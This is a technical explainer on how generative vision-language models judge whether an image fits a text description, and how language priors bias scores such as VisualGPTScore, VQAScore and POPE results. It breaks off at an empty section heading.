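# Generative multimodal models as judges of whether an image fits a description, and how the description biases their verdicts

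## Classifiers that predict through a written description

An image classifier sorts images into categories. Most modern classifiers do this with millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights what rule the classifier follows. A language-bottleneck classifier instead uses a few example images to infer a description, which is a phrase or sentence that states a concept. It then classifies new images only by checking whether they fit the description. The description is called a bottleneck because what the classifier learned from the examples can affect its classifications only through those words.

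Suppose a birdwatcher supplies three photographs that belong to a group (an eagle, a parrot, a falcon) and three that do not (a heron, a kingfisher, a woodpecker). The classifier generates candidate descriptions. "A large bird" fails because it includes the heron and excludes the parrot. "A bird with a hooked bill" fits the first three photographs and none of the others, so the classifier keeps it and stops using the photographs. To classify a new picture, a model called the interpreter takes the picture and the description and returns a verdict or a score of fit. For a picture of an osprey, which has a hooked bill, the verdict should be "yes".

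### Finding the description

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, set this procedure out in three phases. They first train the interpreter, f(x; η, w), on many tasks that come with descriptions; x is an image, w a description and η the interpreter's weights. For a new concept they freeze the weights and search for the words that best fit the examples:

w* = argmin over w of Σⱼ L( f(xⱼ; η, w), yⱼ )

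Here yⱼ is the correct label of example xⱼ, and the loss L is a penalty for wrong predictions. Searching all possible sentences is infeasible, so a proposal model, which works much like an image captioner, generates a few candidates (ten per task in the image experiments). The interpreter scores each candidate on the examples, and the one with the lowest loss becomes w*. In the last phase, f(x; η, w*) classifies new images.

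The image test used synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. The classifier received four pictures of a concept such as "a blue shape near a yellow triangle" and had to decide whether a fifth picture showed the same concept, which was true half the time. It was right in 70% of cases, against 64% for the best baselines, which did not predict through a written description.

The bottleneck can reduce accuracy, however. Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, tested the same method on photographs of birds, with five species to choose from and one example of each. It was 53.96% accurate, compared with 57.97% for a baseline that used no language. Their own method, which used descriptions only as a training signal and then discarded the language component, reached 61.24%. They attributed the bottleneck's lower accuracy to scarce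 language data, since the model had to write descriptions at test time and some were factually wrong.

A classifier can also use the image along with the description. *Improving Few-Shot Image Classification Using Machine- and User-Generated Natural Language Descriptions* (Nishida, Nishida and Nishioka, 2022) reports 67.53% accuracy for this approach on the bird task, or 73.08% with descriptions written by people. With a randomly chosen description, accuracy was still 58.89%, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the decision evidently comes straight from the image, and someone who reads the description cannot tell how much. Only a strict bottleneck, in which the classifier sees the description but not the image, guarantees that the decision is based on the description.

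Newer systems use large pretrained models for these tasks. In *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), one model describes ten images of a class and a language model merges the descriptions into one. In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) start from one positive image and a few negatives and call the same model three times. The first call lists candidate attributes of the positive image, the second removes those that the negatives rule out, and the third applies the rest to the new image. With the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, this procedure raised balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on fitting and on non-fitting images) from 0.551 to 0.693. Without the procedure, the strongest models they tested, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Terra, scored 0.748 and 0.714, or 0.904 and 0.886 when the prompt included a hint that a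 single shape, texture or pattern defined the concept.

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, skip the example images altogether. They ask the language model GPT-3 which visual features distinguish, say, a hen in a photo, and collect the answers as a set of descriptors D(c) for the class c. The score of an image x for that class is the average over the descriptors:

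s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) · Σ φ(d, x), summed over every d in D(c)

The function φ, the interpreter, scores how well descriptor d fits image x. If a hen's four descriptors score 0.30, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.20, then s is their average, 0.26, and the classifier picks the class with the highest s. Menon and Vondrick define φ as a log probability, but in practice they use a similarity score from CLIP, a model that compares images with texts. On the standard ImageNet benchmark, the descriptors raised accuracy from 58.46% to 62.97% with the smallest CLIP variant they tried.

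People can also edit the classifier by changing its descriptors. GPT-3's descriptors for "wedding" mostly mentioned a groom in a tuxedo. When Menon and Vondrick added descriptors for other clothing, such as a dashiki or a kimono, the classifier recognized weddings from other cultures considerably better.

### Why the interpreter matters

The classifier accepts whatever images the interpreter scores highly when given the description. If the description is "a bird with a hooked bill" but the interpreter responds to large brown birds on bare branches, then the system detects large brown birds on bare branches. The description is readable but misdescribes the system, because a reader will assume that the classifier accepts birds with hooked bills.

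Results from Andreas and colleagues give a rough idea of how much error comes from this source. When they supplied the true description, so that the interpreter only had to apply it, accuracy rose from 70% to 78%, which left 22% of cases wrong. They also ran a version of their method on a text-editing task, where the description can be a formal pattern that a computer program executes exactly. Replacing the learned interpreter with that program, which has no equivalent for photographs, raised accuracy on the validation data from 76% to 90%.

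The interpreter also helps choose the description, so its errors can affect both that choice and the final prediction. A wrong description can win the search because the interpreter misreads it in a way that fits the examples. Andreas and colleagues report that the inferred descriptions rarely matched the true ones, even though the predictions were often right. They point to harmless reasons, such as several phrasings fitting the same pictures or a partly correct phrase being enough. These may well account for most cases, but a wrong description and a misreading that compensates for it would also produce right predictions.

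Menon and Vondrick found misreadings of this kind in CLIP. The text "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" scored highly on stock photos of jaguars, especially those with the word "stock" printed on them. The ten best matches for "lion, which has tawny or golden fur" included two Chow Chows, a breed of dog. Both texts contain the class name, as descriptor texts do in their standard set-up, so the scores reflect the class name as well as the descriptor.

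In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much the descriptors contribute by replacing them with random words and strings of characters. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 58.57%, compared with 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptors and 57.34% with plain class names. This suggests that most of the gain comes from averaging over many variants of the prompt. The meaning of the descriptors does contribute a little, since adding them to the best random version gave a further 0.7 points. Still, a high score for "a round shape" is weak evidence that the classifier relied on the roundness of anything in the picture.

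### Contrastive encoders and generative models

CLIP is a contrastive encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It judges the osprey like this:

1. An image network turns the photograph into a vector u.
2. A separate text network turns "a bird with a hooked bill" into a vector v of the same length.
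3. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u| |v|), which is high when the vectors point in similar directions.

Training raises the cosine similarity between images and texts that belong together and lowers it for mismatched pairs. The interpreter used by Andreas and colleagues has much the same structure. It takes the dot product of a text vector and an image vector and converts the result into a probability.

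A generative multimodal model is a language model that also receives image features and answers in text. (Papers call it an LVLM, an MLLM or a VLM.) A well-known open example is LLaVA, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its steps are:

1. CLIP's image network, with its weights frozen, turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch of the image.
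2. A small trained layer maps each vector into the space in which the language model represents words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls the results "visual words"; the usual term is image tokens.
3. The image tokens go into one sequence with the tokens of the question, for instance "Does this image show a bird with a hooked bill?"
4. The language model computes a probability for every possible next word, given the whole sequence. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given those before it.

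Liu and colleagues used 158,000 examples to teach the model to answer. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images.

LLaVA thus reuses CLIP's image network but combines the image with the text differently. CLIP reduces the photograph to a single vector, which is the same whether the description is "a hooked bill" or "a straight bill", and uses the description only in the final comparison. LLaVA keeps the image patches available while it processes the question, so the description can affect how much each patch counts.

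This claim needs some care, because the image network of a typical generative model also processes the image without using the question. Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* that this is true of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, and that text and image interact only inside the language model. Even there, image tokens that come before the question cannot draw on it, since each position in the sequence has access only to earlier ones. (Liu and colleagues put the question first in some training examples, which lets the image tokens draw on it.) In the usual order, the description changes only what the model takes from the image.

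Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced this inside four LLaVA models. They cut the connections between groups of tokens, layer by layer, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. In the lower layers, information about the whole image moves into the positions of the question's words. In the middle layers, information about the objects relevant to the question moves into the same positions. In the higher layers, the combined information moves to the last position, where the model produces its answer. Zhang and colleagues used only questions that the models answered correctly, so the experiment doesn't show how errors arise.

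This selectivity ought to help with a small detail such as a bill. It also lets the words sway the verdict in a way they can't in CLIP, because the same layers hold what the language model has learned about which answers usually follow which questions. A result from Thirukovalluru and colleagues may reflect this. They built an image network that also receives the question, and it gained only modestly on POPE, a test that asks about absent objects. They cite earlier work that found text has more influence than the image on that test.

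To use a generative model, one must also choose a readout, the rule that turns the model's output into a verdict. The rule can use the word the model generates, the probability it assigns to "yes", or the likelihood it assigns to the description as text accompanying the image.

### Kinds of error and how to count them

The interpreter can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a "yes" for an image that the description does not fit, and a false rejection is a "no" for an image that it does fit. The table lists ten invented verdicts on "a bird with a hooked bill".

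| New image | Fits? | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey | yes | yes | correct |
| Vulture | yes | yes | correct |
| Macaw | yes | yes | correct |
| Buzzard | yes | yes | correct |
| Barn owl, bill half hidden in feathers | yes | no | false rejection |
| Stork | no | no | correct |
| Egret | no | no | correct |
| Tern | no | yes | false acceptance |
| Nuthatch | no | yes | false acceptance |
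| Falconer's glove, no bird | no | yes | false acceptance |

Precision is the share of acceptances that are correct, here 4 of 7, or 0.57. Recall is the share of fitting images that the interpreter accepts, 4 of 5, or 0.80. The yes-rate is the share of all questions it answers "yes", 7 of 10, or 0.70, although only half of the images fit. Recall alone can make a poor interpreter look good. An interpreter that always answered "yes" would have a recall of 1, but a precision of 0.5 and a yes-rate of 1.

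The false acceptance in the glove example is an object hallucination, meaning that the interpreter reports an object that is absent from the image. Those in the tern and nuthatch examples are attribute hallucinations, meaning that the bird is present but lacks the reported property.

Description-driven hallucination is false acceptance caused by what the text states or suggests rather than by what the image shows. The tern may or may not be an example. The phrase "hooked bill" may have tipped the verdict, or the bill may have been a blur of a few pixels that the interpreter would have misjudged under any wording. The table doesn't show which. Finding out requires changing the words while keeping the image, or removing the image while keeping the words. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) removes the image. It tests whether Llama 3.2 Vision can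 decide if an image supports a text, contradicts it or does neither, and in some trials it gives the model a completely black image. An interpreter that reports a hooked bill in a black image can't have based that report on what the image shows.

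## Scoring a description by probability: VisualGPTScore and VQAScore

Two of the scores that a generative multimodal model can provide are probabilities: the probability of the description given the image, and the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the image fits the description. The same network produces both, but what it has learned about which text is likely distorts them differently.

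### The likelihood of a description

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the VisualGPTScore, which is the likelihood of a text t given an image i. For a text with tokens t₁ to tₘ, it is the usual product of token probabilities:

P(t | i) = P(t₁ | i) · P(t₂ | t₁, i) · … · P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁, i)

The text already exists, so the model can compute all the factors in one pass without generating anything. Every extra token makes the product smaller, which would penalize long texts. In practice, the score is therefore the geometric mean of the factors.

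Bayes' rule shows what this likelihood consists of:

P(t | i) = P(t) · P(i | t) / P(i)

P(t) is the language prior, meaning how probable the text is before the image is taken into account. P(i | t) is how probable the image is among all the images that the text could accompany. When several texts compete for one image, P(i) is the same for all of them. Text a therefore beats text b exactly when

P(i | a) / P(i | b) > P(b) / P(a)

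The left side is the evidence from the image, and the right side is how much more common b is than a. If b is ten times as common, the image has to favour a by more than ten to one for a to score higher. When the relevant detail is small or blurred, the evidence rarely reaches that ratio, so the more common sentence usually scores higher, whichever sentence fits the image.

This example uses invented numbers (real sentences have far smaller probabilities). An avocet is a wading bird whose bill curves upwards. The candidate descriptions are "a bird with a hooked bill", which is fairly common in captions, and "a bird with an upturned bill", which is rare.

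| | "hooked bill" | "upturned bill" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior P(t) | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| Likelihood given an osprey photo | 0.0300 | 0.0005 |
| Likelihood given an avocet photo | 0.0080 | 0.0040 |
| Osprey likelihood divided by prior | 30 | 5 |
| Avocet likelihood divided by prior | 8 | 40 |

"Hooked bill" has the higher likelihood for both birds. The avocet photo favours "upturned bill" by five to one, but the prior favours "hooked bill" by ten to one. Dividing the likelihood by the prior gives the right answer for both photos.

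### Dividing by the prior

A preference for common texts is not always a mistake. If the task is to guess which caption accompanied a picture on the web, common captions really are more likely. Lin and colleagues therefore derive their correction from a difference between the texts in the training data and the texts in the task. They assume that things look the same in both, so that P(i | t) stays fixed, and that only the frequencies of the texts differ. Then

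P_task(t | i) ∝ P_train(t | i) · P_task(t) / P_train(t)

If the frequencies are the same, the fraction is 1 and the plain likelihood is the right score. If all candidates are equally probable beforehand, the right score is P(t | i) / P(t). To cover the cases in between, they assume that P_task(t) is proportional to P_train(t) to the power 1 − α, with α between 0 and 1, and obtain

score = P(t | i) / P(t)^α

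In the avocet example, "hooked bill" has twice the likelihood and ten times the prior, so the correction reverses the choice once 10^α exceeds 2, or α exceeds about 0.3.

With α = 1, the logarithm of this score is the pointwise mutual information of text and image, log[P(t, i) / (P(t) · P(i))]. It measures how much more often the two occur together than they would if they were independent. It tends to inflate the scores of rare texts, because it divides by P(t), which is very small for them. An α below 1 limits this inflation.

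The model needs an image as input, so it doesn't give P(t) directly. One can estimate P(t) by averaging P(t | i) over many training images, but Lin and colleagues found that using images of random noise instead takes less computation. In a test with the captioning model BLIP, three noise images worked at least as well as 1,000 training images.

Chung, Lim and colleagues (2025) independently developed nearly the same score in *MASS*. For each token, they take the logarithm of its probability given the image, subtract the logarithm of its probability given a black image, and average the differences over the text. They tested the score on 723 grey pictures of fruit and vegetables, where the correct caption was, for example, "This tomato is gray" and the incorrect one "This tomato is red". The uncorrected likelihood was higher, on average, for the natural colour in a third of the 20 types of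 fruit and vegetable, while the MASS score was higher for grey in all but one.

*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) measures the strength of the prior for each item by removing the image and comparing the probability of the word the model would then choose with that of the correct word. The score is the first probability divided by the sum of both. If the text alone gives "red" a probability of 0.60 and the correct word, "grey", 0.02, the score is 0.60 / 0.62, or 0.97, and the image would have to shift the probabilities a lot for the model to choose "grey".

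Whether the correction helps depends on what the wrong candidates are like. In one part of the ARO benchmark, they are scrambled versions of the true caption, like "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water". BLIP, choosing by likelihood, picked the true caption out of five in 99.5% of cases. But it also did so in 99.1% of cases when Lin and colleagues gave it noise instead of the picture, so the near-perfect result is almost no evidence about its use of images. Full correction (α = 1) removed the useful prior and cut accuracy to 44.5%.

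The wrong captions in another benchmark, SugarCrepe, are fluent. The best α raised accuracy there from 91.0–93.3%, depending on the subset, to 92.4–97.4%, while full correction lowered it to 83.2–85.9%. The candidates in a language-bottleneck classifier are also written by a model that produces fluent phrases, so they probably resemble SugarCrepe's captions more than ARO's. If so, some correction should help, but α needs tuning on labelled examples.

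The prior can lower accuracy even when the test texts aren't unusual. Lin and colleagues tested random image-text pairs from BLIP's own training data, so the text frequencies matched and the plain likelihood ought to have worked best. Choosing the likeliest of 100 candidate texts gave the right one for 59.0% of images, and fully correcting for the prior raised this to 94.0%. BLIP evidently assigns common texts more probability than their frequency in the training data justifies.

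### Choosing a description and ranking images

The prior P(t) doesn't affect how images rank against a fixed description, because dividing every score by the same number leaves their order unchanged. In the table, the osprey outscores the avocet on "hooked bill" (0.0300 to 0.0080) and the avocet outscores the osprey on "upturned bill" (0.0040 to 0.0005), with or without the correction.

The test on BLIP's training data supports this. With 100 candidates, ranking by the same likelihoods picked the right text for only 59.0% of images but the right image for 97.0% of texts. With 1,000 candidates, the figures were 37.1% and 93.1%.

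In a language-bottleneck classifier, the language prior therefore mainly distorts the search for a description. If the search compares raw likelihoods, a common phrase can score higher than a rarer one that fits the examples better. Once the description is fixed, the likelihood can still rank new images by how well they fit it.

To accept or reject a single image, however, the classifier needs a cut-off as well as a ranking. A cut-off on the raw likelihood that suits a common description will be far too high for a rare one. Dividing by the prior puts descriptions on a more comparable scale, but it doesn't supply the cut-off. In the invented example, the avocet photo makes "a bird with a hooked bill" eight times as likely as it is on average, because most images contain no bird, so a rule that accepted every ratio above 1 would wrongly accept the photo.

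### Asking for a "Yes"

A largely overlapping group, Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, moved the description from the answer into the question. Their VQAScore puts the text into a template, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no.", and takes the probability that the answer is "Yes":

VQAScore(i, t) = P("Yes" | i, question about t)

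The score is now the probability of the same word, "Yes", for every description, so a rare description no longer scores lower for being an improbable sentence. The model's expectations can still affect the score, because a question about a plausible scene may have a high probability of "Yes" before the model receives any image, and this probability can differ from one description to the next.

*Readout Blindness* (2026) offers a way to check any readout for such effects. Each test item is given the image from a different item, while the captions, correct answers and model stay the same. If accuracy then differs from chance, the readout is biased toward certain answers even without the right image. In this paper, which tests spatial direction, all five readouts had accuracies far from chance after the swap. The paper therefore also reports how much accuracy the right image adds, which is more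 informative than accuracy alone.

VQAScore works with existing models such as LLaVA-1.5. Lin and colleagues also trained their own model, CLIP-FlanT5, by replacing LLaVA-1.5's language model with FlanT5. FlanT5 encodes the image tokens and the question together, so the question can affect how the model represents the image, which it can't do in LLaVA-1.5.

### Winoground

The usual test for these scores is Winoground, a benchmark that Thrush and colleagues published in 2022. Each of its 400 examples consists of two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "the moon is over the cow" and its reverse. Recognizing the objects is no help, since both captions mention the same ones. If caption t₀ belongs to image i₀ and t₁ to i₁, a score s earns points as follows:

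- The text score requires the right caption to win for each image: s(i₀, t₀) > s(i₀, t₁) and s(i₁, t₁) > s(i₁, t₀).
- The image score requires the right image to win for each caption: s(i₀, t₀) > s(i₁, t₀) and s(i₁, t₁) > s(i₀, t₁).
- The group score requires all four.

Random scores pass the text test in 25% of examples and the image test equally often. They pass the group test in 16.7% of examples (one in six), because the two correct pairs must have the two highest of the four scores. A method that always prefers the more common caption gets one image right and the other wrong, so it never passes the text test. The same tests can be applied to the two bird descriptions, although they don't share all their words. The raw likelihoods would pass the image test and fail the text test, and the corrected likelihoods would pass both.

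The table gives results from the VQAScore paper, except for the two VisualGPTScore rows, which come from the earlier one.

| Judge | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| CLIP-FlanT5, VQAScore | 60.0 | 57.5 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4V, GPT4V-Eval | 44.5 | 49.0 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4V, VIEScore | 40.8 | 39.3 | 34.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VQAScore | 45.5 | 41.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VisualGPTScore with α = 1 | 44.3 | 37.0 | 27.5 |
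| LLaVA-1.5, VisualGPTScore | 36.3 | 37.0 | 24.8 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP, cosine similarity | 27.8 | 11.5 | 7.8 |

The two VisualGPTScore rows match the algebra exactly. Correcting for the prior raises the text score by eight points and leaves the image score at 37.0. For LLaVA, Chung and colleagues report a higher image score with MASS (31.8) than with their uncorrected baseline (24.7), but subtracting a constant can't have caused the increase. The baseline averages token probabilities, whereas MASS averages their logarithms, and that difference can reorder images.

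CLIP's group score is well below chance, which suggests a systematic preference. Its image score of 11.5 means that one of the two images often scores higher for both captions, as expected if word order barely changes CLIP's text vector. Newer contrastive encoders still have this problem. *Long Story Short* (2025) reports a group score of 10.3 for SigLIP.

LLaVA-1.5 scores slightly higher with VQAScore than with the corrected likelihood, but the gap is only about one standard error, which is roughly 2.3 points for a score near 30 on 400 examples. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such benchmarks, criticizes Winoground for its small size and for giving no partial credit. CLIP-FlanT5's 16.2-point lead over LLaVA-1.5 is much too large to be noise. Lin and colleagues attribute it to the two-way encoding of image and question, but FlanT5 had also trained on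 more than 400 language datasets, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes.

GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading version of GPT-4, was at a disadvantage because its API did not reveal the probabilities of its answers. The methods GPT4V-Eval and VIEScore instead ask it to write a rating, such as a number from 0 to 100. Its results therefore depend on these written ratings, and Lin and colleagues expect that it would have done better with probabilities.

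### A biased word and an informative probability

A test of LLaVA-1.5 by Lin and colleagues gives good reason to expect this. They asked the model yes-or-no questions that the program Davidsonian, described below, derived from Winoground captions. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "no". Taken as verdicts, these answers are false acceptances, and an interpreter that makes so many is nearly useless.

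Yet the probabilities behind those answers can still be informative. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.97 for a picture of the moon over a cow and 0.80 for a picture of a cow over the moon. It generates "yes" both times, but the right picture has the higher score. A rough formula separates the possible influences:

log[P("Yes") / P("No")] = e(i, t) + b(t) + c

Here e(i, t) is the evidence that the image fits the text, b(t) is the effect of the particular wording, and c is a general tendency to say yes. The generated word depends on whether the sum is above zero, so a large c turns nearly every answer into "yes". When we compare two scores, c cancels out. If the description stays the same, b(t) also cancels out, much as P(t) did for the likelihood, but it can still distort a choice between descriptions. An error specific to one combination of image and text never cancels out,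 for example when a kitchen scene makes the model report a kettle that isn't there.

An experiment with CLIP-FlanT5 shows how much information is lost by scoring only the generated word. Lin and colleagues compared two scoring methods using the same model and question. The probability of "Yes" gave a group score of 46.0, while the generated word, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for anything else, gave 15.3.

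The text and image scores for the generated word were also 15.3, because the word has only two values and ties get no credit. A correct pair scores higher than a wrong one only if it gets a "yes" and the wrong pair doesn't, so all three scores require four correct verdicts. This model ranked all four pairs correctly in nearly half of the examples, but gave four correct verdicts in fewer than one in six.

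A language-bottleneck classifier needs verdicts on single images, so it matters whether a well-chosen cut-off could recover some of this information. Lin and colleagues report results on DrawBench, a set of generated images that people had labelled as matching their descriptions or not. They use the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random matching pair scores higher than a random non-matching one. It was 82.2% for LLaVA-1.5 with VQAScore and 85.3% for CLIP-FlanT5, compared with 49.1% for CLIP, which is no better than guessing. These comparisons are across different descriptions, so a single cut-off on the probability of "Yes" would separate the pairs reasonably well, though far from perfectly.

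The readout also depends on how the question and answer are worded, even when the image and the meaning of the description stay the same. Across 16 wordings of the question, LLaVA-1.5's group score on Winoground ranged from 18.2 to 35.0, while CLIP-FlanT5's stayed between 40.8 and 46.5. But CLIP-FlanT5's score fell from 46.0 to 18.0 when the question asked for "correct or wrong" and the readout was the probability of "Correct".

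### Splitting a description into questions

An image can be hard to judge against a description that makes several claims at once. TIFA and Davidsonian, two methods from 2023, use a language model to split the description into simpler questions, which a generative multimodal model then answers from the image. TIFA writes multiple-choice questions and scores the image by the share of answers that match the expected ones. Davidsonian writes yes-or-no questions and records which questions depend on others. For "the moon is over the cow", it asks whether there is a moon, whether there is a cow and whether the moon is over the cow, and it skips the last question if the answer about the cow is "no".

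This is useful to someone who relies on the description as an explanation. If the interpreter accepts a tern as "a bird with a hooked bill", the separate answers show whether it went wrong on the bird or on the bill.

On Winoground, however, both methods had a group score of only 15.5 with LLaVA-1.5, about half that of VQAScore with the same model. Splitting a description into questions often loses the relation that matters. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", Davidsonian generates the questions "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?". Both answers are also "yes" for an image in which the moods are swapped.

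These methods also rely on generated answers, so their low scores have two possible causes. Lin and colleagues separated them by running all four combinations on CLIP-FlanT5:

| Group score on Winoground | Generated word | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidsonian's questions | 9.8 | 28.3 |
| One question about the whole text | 15.3 | 46.0 |

Keeping Davidsonian's questions but changing the readout adds 18.5 points, and then asking about the whole text instead adds another 17.7. The questions and the readout thus contributed about equally to Davidsonian's deficit.

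Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, identified a further flaw that leads to false rejections. Davidsonian and several later methods assume that the right answer to every question is "yes". If the description is "a kitchen with no people" and the question is "Are there people?", the correct answer for an image that fits is "no", but these methods lower the score for that answer.

The consequences are clear on NegBench, where the model has to choose among four captions for a photograph and guessing gives 25%. When the correct caption was negated, a version of TIFA that uses probabilities was right in 2.6% of cases and Davidsonian in 10.7%, both with the recent open model Qwen3.5-27B. VQAScore, whose single question contains the negation, was right in 84.4%.

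DEPICT replaces the assumed "yes" with a second answer. The model answers each question once from the image and once from the description alone, and the score for the question is the probability that the two answers agree:

a = pᵥ · pₜ + nᵥ · nₜ

Here pᵥ and nᵥ are the probabilities of "yes" and "no" given the image, and pₜ and nₜ are those given the description. Suppose that for an empty kitchen, the probability of "yes" to "Are there people?" is 0.10 from the image and 0.05 from the description, and "no" has the remaining probability. The older rule scores this question 0.10, while scoring by agreement gives 0.10 · 0.05 + 0.90 · 0.95, or 0.86. Each question has the weight |pₜ − nₜ|, so questions that the description leaves open count for less. The final score is the mean of the weighted average across questions and the VQAScore for the whole description.

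With Qwen3.5-27B, changing the rule raised accuracy on all of NegBench from 19.1% to 88.3%. The complete method reached 86.9%, compared with 84.7% for VQAScore. The complete method's scores also matched human ratings of generated images somewhat better. On GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts with images from several generators, its rank correlation was 0.720, compared with 0.698 for VQAScore and 0.549 for Davidsonian.

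Agreement doesn't prove that the model saw the image correctly, though. Ramos and colleagues point out that the same model gives both answers, so an expectation that affects both can make them agree on a hallucination. In one failure they describe, the model handled the negation correctly but gave a probability of about 0.7 to a bottle that wasn't in the photograph. DEPICT then ranked the correct caption, in which there was no bottle, third out of four.

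### Where the figures stand in late 2026

The Winoground results from 2024 are badly out of date. Ramos and colleagues ran VQAScore on eleven recent open models. Group scores ranged from 19.8 for a variant of Gemma 4 without a vision encoder to 76.7 for Qwen3.6-27B, with Qwen3.5-27B at 75.5. Size alone explains little of the spread, since Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters scored 66.2 and InternVL3.5 with 14 billion scored 40.7. When Qwen3.5-27B reasoned step by step before answering, its VQAScore result rose to 78.2, and DEPICT with reasoning reached 80.0. The DEPICT result is 5.5 points below the human score, whereas CLIP-FlanT5 was 39.5 points below it in 2024. Closed models, which Ramos and colleagues did not test, may be closer still.

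*A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) used VQAScore to compare image generators and found that CLIP-FlanT5 distinguished them less clearly than GPT-4o did, although the two models' scores followed similar trends.

Even with better models, the method of reading out an answer still matters. Ramos and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B one set of questions and scored its answers in two ways, both times treating "yes" as the right answer to every question. The model's group score on Winoground was 64.8 when they used probabilities and 48.5 when they used the generated words.

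Reasoning also pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which creates ties, and on a subset of GenAI-Bench it lowered VQAScore's correlation with human ratings from 0.712 to 0.664. It helped on Winoground, partly because the share of images for which the model rejected both captions fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. One of the two captions always fits, so rejecting both means wrongly rejecting one. LLaVA-1.5 mostly made the opposite error, accepting captions that didn't fit.

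## POPE: asking about objects that are not in the image

The simplest description an interpreter can receive names a single object, such as "a chair". Li, Du and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark around such descriptions, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. It consists of yes-or-no questions like "Is there a chair in the image?", and the correct answer to half of them is "no". The wording is neutral, unlike "What colour is the chair?", which implies that there is one.

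Earlier tests of object hallucination had models write captions and then counted the mentioned objects that were not in the images. Li and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the prompt. When they asked LLaVA for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", the share of mentioned objects that were absent rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. Counting also requires hand-written rules for finding objects in free text, which is much harder than finding a "yes" or a "no".

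### Three ways to choose an absent object

The pictures are 500 photographs from COCO, a collection in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. Each photograph contains more than three of them. Three questions per photograph name objects that are present, and three name objects that are absent. POPE has three settings, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen:

- In the random setting, they can be any of the objects that the photograph lacks.
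- In the popular setting, they are the three most frequent objects in the whole dataset that the photograph lacks.
- In the adversarial setting, they are the three missing objects that most often appear together with the things in the photograph.

For a photograph of a kitchen without a refrigerator, the random setting might produce a question about a giraffe, and the adversarial setting one about a refrigerator, which is absent but plausible. Each setting has 3,000 questions, 1,500 of them about absent objects. All settings use the same photographs and the same questions about present objects, so if a model does worse in the adversarial setting, the choice of absent objects must be responsible.

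POPE keeps the image the same and changes the object named in the question, which is one way to detect hallucination caused by the description. The comparison is imperfect because the objects differ in more than plausibility. For example, a cup is smaller than a giraffe and easier to confuse with something else on the table.

### The 2023 results

The table shows three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested. The false acceptance counts follow from the yes-rates and recall that they published.

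| Model | Setting | Accuracy | Yes-rate | False acceptances (of 1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | random | 54.4% | 95.4% | 1,364 |
| LLaVA | popular | 52.4% | 97.4% | 1,424 |
| LLaVA | adversarial | 50.8% | 99.1% | 1,475 |
| MiniGPT-4 | random | 77.8% | 54.8% | 405 |
| MiniGPT-4 | popular | 68.3% | 64.1% | 687 |
| MiniGPT-4 | adversarial | 66.6% | 66.7% | 751 |
| InstructBLIP | random | 88.7% | 55.2% | 247 |
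| InstructBLIP | popular | 81.4% | 62.6% | 468 |
| InstructBLIP | adversarial | 74.4% | 69.0% | 669 |

LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly every question, as did the two models not shown. An interpreter like this would accept almost any image as showing almost any object, so we could not trust any description as an account of what it detects.

InstructBLIP made a more specific error. It recognized 93–94% of the present objects in every setting, so almost all of its loss in accuracy came from false acceptances, which rose from 16% of the absent objects in the random setting to 45% in the adversarial one. This increase must depend on which objects the questions name, because a general lean towards "yes" would have raised false acceptances equally in all three settings.

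POPE's main measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 66.7% on POPE, so LLaVA's scores of 67.0–68.7% are little better than answering "yes" every time. This also weakens an argument for POPE's stability. Li and colleagues gave LLaVA four wordings of the question and F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, but a model that says "yes" to almost every question will score close to 66.7% whatever the wording.

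### Common objects and common companions

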